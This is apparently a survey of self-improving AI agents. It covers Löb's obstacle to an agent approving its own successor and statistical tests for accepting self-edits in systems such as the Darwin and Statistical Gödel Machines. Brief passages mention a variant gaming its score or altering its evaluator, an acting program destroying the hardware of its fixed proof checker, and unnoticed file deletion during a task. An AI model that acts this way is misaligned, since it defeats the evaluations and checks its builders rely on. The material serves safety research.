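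If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T never proves a contradiction". By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own design

Fallenstein and Soares work out the consequences in a simple model. An agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, called the suggester, that it does not fully trust. The suggester may propose an action a together with a proof in T that U(a) ≥ U(fallback), where U is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

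Now the agent considers creating a successor with the same design, and tries to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either use its fallback or take an action a for which T proves U(a) ≥ U(fallback).
2. If T proves U(a) ≥ U(fallback), then U(a) ≥ U(fallback).
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.

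A person who trusts T will accept this argument. But the agent has to carry it out inside T, and it needs step 2 for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for an action only if it already proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback. To prove step 2 for every possible action, T would have to prove that even plainly disastrous actions are no worse than the fallback.

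The agent could check any particular proof its successor produced, but it would have to predict all of them before creating the successor. Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* that a self-improving agent cannot do this. Their reason, which they call the Vingean principle, is that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

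Adding step 2 to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

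The obstacle prevents this mistake. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. A solution must let the agent trust its successors enough to approve safe rewrites, but not so much that it can leave everything to them.

### The criticism of the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines. If a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself into another one with the same proof system, it cannot prove that this system is consistent. It might rewrite itself only into machines with weaker proof systems, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

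They also find that the machine cannot prove its target theorem, that switching is better than waiting (continuing to run its present searcher). If the axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could prove anything, and by luck it might install the best possible program. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out this accident or prove that any switch is strictly better than waiting. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem, which accepts a rewrite that is no worse than waiting. This does not avoid the problem, because the machine still has to set an upper limit on the value of waiting.

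The criticism is strong for open-ended tasks, but it does not cover a task in which pressing a lever earns the maximum reward at every step. Waiting wastes at least one step, and even a program installed by accident could not make up the loss, so the machine needs no proof of consistency. However, *AI reflection problem* notes that the machine then goes straight to the best strategy and never gets to upgrade its proof checker.

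Schmidhuber gives another example that looks easy, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its searcher with negligible overhead. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and to prove that they will be, the machine would again have to assume that its own proofs are sound.

Schmidhuber's answers to common questions about the machine date from 2006, before this criticism. When asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, he answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful for all the later ones it affects. This assumes that such a proof is available, which Fallenstein and Soares dispute. Schmidhuber also suggested that a realistic machine would work with probabilities because real hardware makes errors, and that this avoids some consistency problems. For example, if a prediction is only 99% certain, a different outcome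 does not contradict the axioms. But the machine would still have to trust its proofs about probabilities. Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle in his interview with MIRI.

### Partial answers

The simplest way around the obstacle is to have each agent approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each system Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. No system has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the approval. But after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can approve no more by this argument. Starting from a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

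*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a principle of this kind in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. The principle lets a user who has proved that P is provable conclude P. To justify this step, the user has to make an assumption that is not part of the system, namely that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists.

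Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of systems, each of which can prove the next one sound for certain statements, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. These statements have the form "for every number n, ψ(n)", where a computer can check each ψ(n). For example, ψ(n) could be "up to time n, the AI has not destroyed the world". Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can take this form if the rewards are computable and later rewards are discounted enough to keep the total finite. The form does not cover "someone will eventually press the button", because no check up to a given time can disprove it.

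The online essay *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* points to two constructions that avoid both the obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The consistency waterfall modifies an earlier chain of proof systems, and parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed level of a system with an unspecified number. The essay presents neither as a final solution, and one remaining concern is how an agent can trust its own reasoning.

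Real agents are also unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, as Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge in the abstract that MIRI published. They studied proofs because these seemed the best available formal model of reasoning about a smarter successor. An agent that works with probabilities can approve a successor that is probably right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong had already noted that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but had not shown that they would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do preserve them. These are basic results for idealised agents. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system, in which Christiano and others replaced proofs with probabilities, had the procrastination paradox in almost the same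 form.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them as it computes. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements, with prices set so that no program can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner that works this way comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement about that probability now. But this trust is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and it concerns beliefs rather than the decision to build a successor.

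Christiano, Neyman and Xu relax the requirement further in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), where they look for an estimator that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If such an estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate on learning that a good argument for a conclusion exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but that is a conjecture about a kind of estimator they were still trying to define.

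A more practical solution is to limit what the agent may rewrite. Nik Weaver suggests in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a successor might be allowed to think but not to act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean barring it from changing some of its source code. If the same unchanging proof checker has to approve every new version's proposals, the agent never has to prove that a new checker is sound, but the builder has to trust the original one.

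A participant in *AI reflection problem* proposes a similar design, in which a fixed program searches for proofs and replaces only the program that acts on the world. He also points out that the acting program could destroy the hardware that the fixed program runs on. A proof about the code alone cannot rule this out, because the danger comes from what the program does to its surroundings.

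## Accepting a change on test scores

The practical alternative to a proof is to test the changed agent and compare its score with its parent's. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach for the Darwin Gödel Machine because the effect of a change depends on the model and the tasks. A tool for running tests, for example, may help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another. An experiment can show whether the tool helps without explaining why, but the score depends partly on luck.

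### Three checks, from cheap to expensive

A new variant may fail to run, run but no longer be able to edit code, or do both but solve fewer tasks than its parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine checks for these failures in that order. It discards any variant that does not compile or that fails the ten-task editing check, since such a variant can neither solve programming tasks nor modify itself. It archives every other variant regardless of score, and the score affects only how likely the system is to build on that variant. Stricter systems keep a variant only if it scores better than its parent.

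Testing in stages saves money. Variants that pass the ten-task check attempt 50 more tasks. A variant attempts another 140, for 200 in all, only if it solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. With the model the agents used, 60 tasks from SWE-bench cost about $350, or nearly $6 each. At that price, testing all 80 variants in a run on 200 tasks would cost about $93,000. The whole staged run cost about $22,000, including the edits.

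Short early tests also reject good variants. Zhang and colleagues ran a second search on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark with programming tasks in several languages. A variant had to solve at least five of ten tasks to move on to the 50-task test. A variant that solves half of all such tasks on average would fail the ten-task test 38% of the time. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues penalize an unlucky start even more by giving an agent that fails the first stage a zero for every task it did not attempt.

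### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose that a search produces 80 variants, that each truly solves 40% of tasks, and that the system tests each on 60. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/60) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, so the best variant will appear to solve about 55% of tasks. Anyone who looked only at this variant would see a gain of 15 points where there is none.

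| Tasks per variant | Standard error (points) | Average best score among 80 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 78% |
| 60 | 6.3 | 55% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 48% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 45% |

The calculation treats every result as an independent coin flip, but variants of one agent tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so real scores differ somewhat less than it predicts.

Testing the leading variants on more tasks corrects part of the error. A lucky variant that solved 33 of its first 60 tasks would solve about 56 of the next 140 (40%), for a total of 89 out of 200, or 44.5%. The total is still somewhat inflated because it includes the 60 tasks used to select the variant. Scoring the variant only on the 140 new tasks would avoid this.

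Both Zhang teams retested their best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, most of which they had not used during the search. The figures for *Hyperagents* are medians of five runs.

| | 50 search tasks | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, first agent | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, best agent | 38.0% | 30.7% |
| *Hyperagents*, first agent | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| *Hyperagents*, best agent | 34.0% | 26.7% |

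Both best scores fell by 7.3 points, but probably for different reasons. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent did equally well on both sets of tasks, so the search tasks do not seem to have been easier. The drop in its best score therefore probably came from selection luck or from edits that suited those 50 tasks in particular, and the measured gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5. In *Hyperagents*, the first agent's score also fell, by 5.6 points, which suggests that its search tasks were easier overall. Its gain shrank only from 20.0 points to 18.3. In both cases most of the improvement remained, although the search scores overstated how good the agents were.

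Luck does more damage when a system adopts every change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own prompts, using the same 40 problems to judge each edit. In runs where no large improvement was available, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes each. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain, and the most fragile agent ended 4.9 points worse than it started. These agents changed only their prompts, but the same rule would also let through useless changes to code.

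### The price of certainty

A fairer comparison runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. Each task then counts as +1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. The average of these numbers is the observed gain, g. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true value. If the new version is really no better, the chance of observing a gain of at least g on n tasks is at most

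exp(−n × g²/2)

A builder who plans 80 such tests and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can allow each test 0.05/80, or 0.000625. For an observed gain of ten points, g is 0.1, so the test needs

n ≥ 2 × ln(1/0.000625)/0.1² ≈ 1,476 tasks

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, running just the new version on 1,476 tasks would cost about $8,600. Using new tasks for each of the 80 tests would require 118,080 tasks. Even with 1,476 tasks per test, a variant whose true gain is ten points would show a smaller gain about half the time and fail. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many tasks are enough to accept a real gain with a chosen probability. By that formula, 3,585 tasks are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true ten-point gain.

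These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on almost every task. Two versions of one agent usually agree on most tasks. Wu and colleagues also use an exact test that counts only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the new version is no better, the chance that it is the one that solved any such task is at most one half, as in a coin flip. Suppose that in 240 tasks the new version alone solves 36 and the old version alone solves 12, which is again a ten-point gain. The chance of getting at least 36 heads in 48 coin flips is about 0.00036, below the limit of 0.000625. So 240 tasks can be enough when the versions disagree on only a fifth of them.

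A test that can stop early saves more. *PACE* treats the comparison as a bet that starts with a stake of 1. When only one version is right, the stake grows by half if it is the new one and shrinks by half if it is the old one. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), and a new version that loses once needs ten wins. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the builder checks the stake, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at a good moment makes false alarms more likely.

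ZayxShawn checked whether the betting test keeps real improvements by giving the agent a harmful instruction that it could remove. The test accepted the removal and no other change, using about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule of keeping every score increase. When the instruction was less harmful, the test gained 14 of the 18 available points, giving up some improvement to make fewer mistakes.

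### An error budget for the whole run

The guarantee in *PACE* applies to each decision separately. If 80 useless variants each have a 5% chance of passing, four will get through on average. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues designed as a statistical version of Schmidhuber's machine, limits the chance of accepting even one useless variant in the whole run.

It does this by dividing a fixed error budget, δ, among the tests. One way is to give test number k the share

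δ/(k × (k + 1))

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. If δ is 5%, the first test's share is 2.5%, the second's is 0.83% and the third's is 0.42%. The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate tests, so it stays below 5%. But each later test requires stronger evidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, accepting an observed ten-point gain would require 738 tasks in the first test and 2,355 in the eightieth.

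The machine therefore separates cheap screening from formal confirmation:

1. It proposes changes and screens them on development tasks, without using any of the budget.
2. It picks a candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the type of test.
3. It reserves the next share of the budget before seeing any results.
4. It collects new evidence and adopts the candidate only if the test passes.
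5. It records the share as spent even if the candidate failed, and continues from whichever version it now has.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small numerical problem, where a program had to find good settings for calculating 36 integrals. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Screening alone accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. With the error budget, no run accepted such a change, and the final settings solved 77.7% of the tasks instead of 75.8%. But these runs needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

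A separate 5% limit on each test did just as well in this experiment and used slightly fewer resources. When the integrals had to be more precise, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same result as the full procedure. In another set of simulations, the error budget led to fewer false acceptances than separate limits but worse final results. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected some useful changes.

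The budget makes most sense where a bad change is harmful or hard to reverse. A system that keeps its earlier versions can recover from a useless edit by building on another variant, so it has less need for a guarantee about the whole run.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the Statistical Gödel Machine to correct for how an agent's own edits change the tasks it encounters. Sengupta left this correction out of the live runs on SWE-bench because it took too long. He also leaves open whether the original guarantee still holds when an agent influences its own data.

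### Edits that repair some tasks and break others

The tasks in the test must include some that the old version already solves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), split the overall change into two parts:

change = Z × (average gain on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change on solved tasks)

If an agent fails 40% of its tasks, an edit that repairs a quarter of the failures adds ten points to its score. If the same edit breaks one in six of the tasks that the agent used to solve, the agent loses those ten points. A test on only the previously failed tasks would still show a large improvement. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), any search that selects on measured scores risks both this kind of forgetting and overfitting to the test.

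Cai and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if the gain on failed tasks clearly outweighs the possible losses elsewhere. When they tried a rule of this kind on 288 proposed changes to an agent that writes data-science code, using 48 test tasks for each, only two passed. Separate tests, with three new runs per task, suggested that 26% to 39% of the changes met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, though these estimates have wide margins of error.

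The rule rejected one good edit for lack of evidence. The edit's estimated contribution from repaired failures was 14.6 points, well above the target of 5, but with so few tasks the lower confidence limit was only 3.8. Additional runs later supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. Such rejections get harder to avoid as agents improve, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm a gain grows at least in inverse proportion to the share of reward still missing.

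### Using the same tasks again and again

The calculations above assume that the edits do not depend on the test tasks. In most of these systems they do, because logs of failed tasks guide the next edit. Zhou and colleagues point out that using related tasks to build, select and report on an agent can make adaptation to the evaluator look like general progress.

Statisticians met the same problem when researchers kept reusing one set of reserved data. Each score reveals a little about the data that the next candidate can exploit. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) address this by placing a program called Thresholdout between the researcher and the reserved data. The researcher may examine a separate training set freely. For each candidate the researcher asks about, Thresholdout compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores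 are close, the program reports only that. If they differ, it gives an answer with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the reserved set, as long as few candidates turn out to be overfitted.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. If the best score is 40% and the margin is three points, an entry that scores 42% is reported as 40%, so its author can't learn from small fluctuations. For k entries and n test items, the worst-case error grows roughly as (log k/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as √k. Going from 80 entries to 6,400 raises the error by about a quarter under the Ladder method and about ninefold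 on an ordinary leaderboard.

Either method would limit the information available to a code agent. An agent can learn far more from the logs of the reserved tasks than from a score, so the builder must hide those logs and let the agent diagnose its failures on other tasks. The Ladder also gives no separate score to variants below the best, so it is better suited to a system that keeps only one version than to one with an archive, which needs scores to choose among many variants.

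Fresh tasks avoid the problem of reuse, but someone has to supply them and a reliable way to check the answers. *Hyperagents* uses a common compromise for paper review and the grading of mathematical solutions. The agents learn from a training set, scores on a validation set determine which agents to build on, and a test set is used only to measure the final choice. The test score is trustworthy as long as nobody uses it to revise the agent and then retests it on the same tasks.

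Running an agent several times on the same tasks reduces the error caused by the foundation model's randomness, since the model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that two thirds of the variation in the earlier example comes from differences between tasks and one third from this randomness. Running all 60 tasks three times would reduce the standard error from 6.3 points to 5.6, while running 180 different tasks once would reduce it to 3.7. Repeats are more useful when comparing two versions on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

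Repeating the whole search tests whether it succeeds reliably. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Selection still inflates the scores, however closely the runs agree, because each run reports its own best variant.

### What a statistical guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees concern the average score on tasks like those in the test. People may later give the agent different tasks, perhaps because it has improved and they now trust it with harder ones. The foundation model may change too. The best Polyglot agent more than doubled the first agent's score when both used o3-mini, the model that solved the tasks during the search. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent scored 33.3% and the first agent 32.0%. A guarantee based on the o3-mini scores, though correct for o3-mini, would have been of little use for Claude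 3.5 Sonnet.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an error budget cannot correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or an altered evaluator. The budget is valid only if the agent can't interfere with the test. If a variant games the score, testing it on more tasks only makes the builder more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The score may also leave out properties that matter, such as whether the agent writes secure code or respects limits on which files it may change. Even if the score covers these properties, an average is a poor measure of rare disasters. If a variant deletes a user's files in one task in a thousand, a test of 60 tasks has a 94% chance of missing it. And if the deletion happens during the test, an evaluator that checks only whether the bug is gone may still count the task as solved.

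## Choosing which earlier version to modify next

After a few rounds, a search has several working variants and needs a rule for choosing which one to edit next. The rule can be to use the latest variant, use the one with the best score so far, or draw at random from an archive of earlier variants, usually with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn.

The rule for choosing which version to modify matters because many edits make the agent worse. Suppose each edit is equally likely to add or remove five points. If every new variant replaces its parent, gains and losses cancel out on average. If the search returns to its best variant after each bad edit, ten edits add 25 points on average. But a greedy rule, which always picks the highest-scoring variant, can get stuck. It never builds on a variant that scores slightly lower but would be easier to improve, and it may keep building on one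 whose high score was due to luck.

SICA uses a greedy rule. It tests each new agent on the whole set of tasks, then has the best agent so far write the next version, with access to the full history of the search (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The gain is large, but it doesn't show whether another rule would have done better.

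### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine draws from an archive. Zhang and colleagues wanted variants with mediocre scores to remain available as stepping stones to better ones. In outline, the search works like this:

```
archive = [first agent and its score]
repeat for 80 edits:
    parent  = draw an agent from the archive by weight
    request = diagnose one weakness of the parent
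    child   = the parent's edited copy of its own code
    score   = test the child
    if the child runs and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
```

An agent's chance of selection is proportional to its weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for weak agents and close to 1 for strong ones, and equals 0.5 at a score of 50%. The second factor favours agents that the search has rarely built on. With three agents in the archive, the calculation might look like this:

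| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 0.500 | 1/10 | 0.050 | 15% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 78% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 1/2 | 0.024 | 7% |

A greedy rule would pick A every time. Without the second factor, A would have a 61% chance and B a 33% chance. Agent C has some chance with or without that factor, because the weight never falls to zero. The weighted rule excludes only agents with a perfect score.

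The second factor does not count children that can no longer edit code, so an agent that repeatedly produces such children keeps its full weight, and the search can waste many edits on it.

After choosing a parent on Polyglot, the search picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random to improve on. On SWE-bench, it sometimes uses a general goal that the designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers, handling the randomness of the model's output or coping with inputs that are too long (Rong He, 2026, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*). The chance that it starts from a failed task instead is between 42% and 75%, depending on which of these three goals apply to the parent.

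When a task fails, o1 diagnoses the failure, as in the `str_replace` example. It summarises the attempt, lists possible improvements and writes one up as a request. The parent then implements the request without seeing the failure that led to it.

### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions. One always edited the latest working agent, one always edited the best agent, and one kept the archive but had the first agent make every edit.

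| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent edits agents from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Agents from the archive edit themselves | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The full system's gain on the whole Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

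The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The latest-agent run and the run with a fixed editor made as many edits but cost about $10,000 each, probably because fewer of their variants worked well enough to need further testing. In each of these two runs, 32.5% of the variants could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full run. Nobody has reported what the cheaper versions would achieve with another $12,000.

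The scores also come from very few runs. The published logs contain one SWE-bench run each for the full system, the latest-agent version and the fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

Rong He reanalysed these logs and found that the average edit changed the SWE-bench score very little. The average change was +1.1 points in the full system, −0.7 with the fixed editor and +0.1 in the latest-agent run. A typical edit in the full system repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

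The diagnosis also had no detectable effect on which failures an edit repaired. Across 145 edits, the variants solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time, and their parents' other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance. The diagnosis may still be useful, since the prompt specifies general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failed task would give the same result. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures with the same proposal, a way to edit a range of lines.

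If the average edit helps so little, the rise from 20% to 50% must come largely from selection. Rong He tested whether selection alone could produce such a rise by simulating searches in which the edits' effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of real edits.

| SWE-bench search | Real best score | Median simulated best score | Range of the middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
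| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Latest agent edits itself | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulations use measurements from the same runs they try to reproduce, so they show only that selection could explain the results. They also suggest how much luck affects a single run. The ranges for the full system and the fixed editor overlap so much that one run of each cannot establish which is better. The simulations did not cover the greedy rule, but its ten-point deficit is also small compared with this spread. The latest-agent rule did much worse than the others on both benchmarks, which is strong evidence for keeping earlier versions but weaker support for this particular way of drawing from them.

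Zhang and colleagues also argue for the archive by noting that the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two variants, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A greedy rule would have abandoned both. But small dips can be noise in the test, so these variants may not have been worse than their parents.

The improvements partly carried over to other models and tasks. With o3-mini, the best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 33.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 23.0% for the first agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 59.5% and 19.0%. The same agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had not seen during the search, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the first agent. The SWE-bench search therefore seems to have produced more broadly useful edits.

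All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since scored higher. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from an agent that used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified before any edits. The paper's best Polyglot agent solved 93.3% of the full benchmark with the same model and 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which leaves little room for further improvement on Polyglot.

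### Judging a version by its descendants

Both the greedy rule and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on agents with good scores having good descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In searches with SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's score only weakly predicted its descendants' best score, with a correlation between 0.27 and 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

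Their Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its whole branch, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for such a branch. The measure is the share of all test attempts in the branch that succeeded:

branch score = successes in the branch / attempts in the branch

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children solved 4, 5 and 6 out of 20. A's branch score is 45/120, or 37.5%. Agent B solved 24 of 60, and its three children solved 11, 12 and 13 out of 20, so B's branch score is 60/120, or 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give A the larger weight, because A's own score is higher and both agents have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's branch score is higher.

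It does not simply pick the highest branch score, because a branch with few attempts may have been unlucky. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ × (1 + successes), τ × (1 + failures))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. The draws vary widely for a branch with few attempts, which gives it a chance to be chosen, and stay close to the branch score for one with many. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It grows during the search, so the choices become less random towards the end.

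The system also decides separately when to edit and when to test. It creates a new agent only if the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of attempts so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and 55 after 800. Otherwise, it tests existing agents on one task at a time, favouring those that have done well, so poor agents use few attempts.

The branch score predicted the score of an agent's best descendant better than the agent's own score did. Its correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more attempts counted for more, and 0.51 and 0.87 when all agents counted equally. To avoid giving the branch score an unfair advantage, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and those of the child branch that contained the best descendant. But they calculated each measure's correlation from a different search, so the measures were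 not predicting the same descendants. A descendant can also look like the best because of luck on a few tasks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good the best final agent from each branch would be. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses none of the budget and that every edit uses one unit. A real search has only an estimate, the average score of the agents in a branch so far, which can differ greatly from the score of the best agent still to come.

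### Learning from other versions' attempts

An archive also contains evidence that could improve the edits themselves. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing an agent but gives the editor more to compare. Besides the usual edit based on one failed attempt, it can make two other kinds:

- A reaction-norm mutation compares the agent's attempts at two different tasks and looks for a recurring weakness.
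- A cross-lineage hybridization compares the agent's attempt with one by an agent from another lineage at the same task. The editor adapts a useful behaviour to the agent's own code and does not copy files from the other agent.

Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. Comparing failures helps only if they have a common cause; otherwise, it directs the editor to the wrong parts. In the researchers' simulations, the advantage disappeared when comparisons did not help locate faults.

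Agents can be compared only if they have tried the same tasks, so the system tests agents more often on tasks that some earlier agent failed.

Group-Evolving Agents changes both the choice of parents and the evidence they receive. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, select two parents at a time by ranking the archive on

score × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four most similar agents. An agent that scores 60% with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12, while one that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15 and ranks higher. The square root reduces the influence of novelty so that performance remains the main criterion.

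Each parent then receives both parents' past edits, along with a failed attempt by each and its log and test results, and uses them to write its own child. This lets both branches use a discovery made in one of them, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine a useful discovery stays in its branch unless another branch happens to make it again.

### Ranking versions by reading their code

Testing a new agent is slow, and a search that waits for the results cannot build on that agent in the meantime. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT; Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to assess new agents early. Without access to tasks or test results, the judge compares each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents in the archive and picks the better agent of each pair.

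SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each agent a strength θ such that

chance that i beats j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with strength 3 would win three quarters of its comparisons with an agent of strength 1. The search then favours parents that rank highly with the judge and on test scores, and that it has not already chosen many times. Until a new agent has its own test result, the search uses the parent's score.

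Ten comparisons by the judge cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. The judge needs the complete source files. In one search, the rank correlation between its ranking and the Polyglot scores was 0.68 with complete files and 0.40 with a list of changes.

A judge can also correct for lucky scores. Fu and colleagues ran a search on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, and fully retested the leading agents three times.

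| Agent | Search test, out of 50 | Average of three full tests, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 26.0 |
| Best search score | 19 | 25.0 |
| Judge's first choice | 18 | 32.7 |

The agent with the best search score turned out to be slightly worse than the starting agent. Its main addition was a step for checking its own work, but the judge noted from the code that this step was probably switched off in normal use. This is only one search, but it illustrates how reading an edit can reveal a problem that the score doesn't reflect.

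### Results at equal budgets

Zhou and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must give each method the same resources, since extra attempts or computation can be mistaken for better self-improvement. The newer systems have all been tested in some comparison of this kind, but the experiments equalize different resources.

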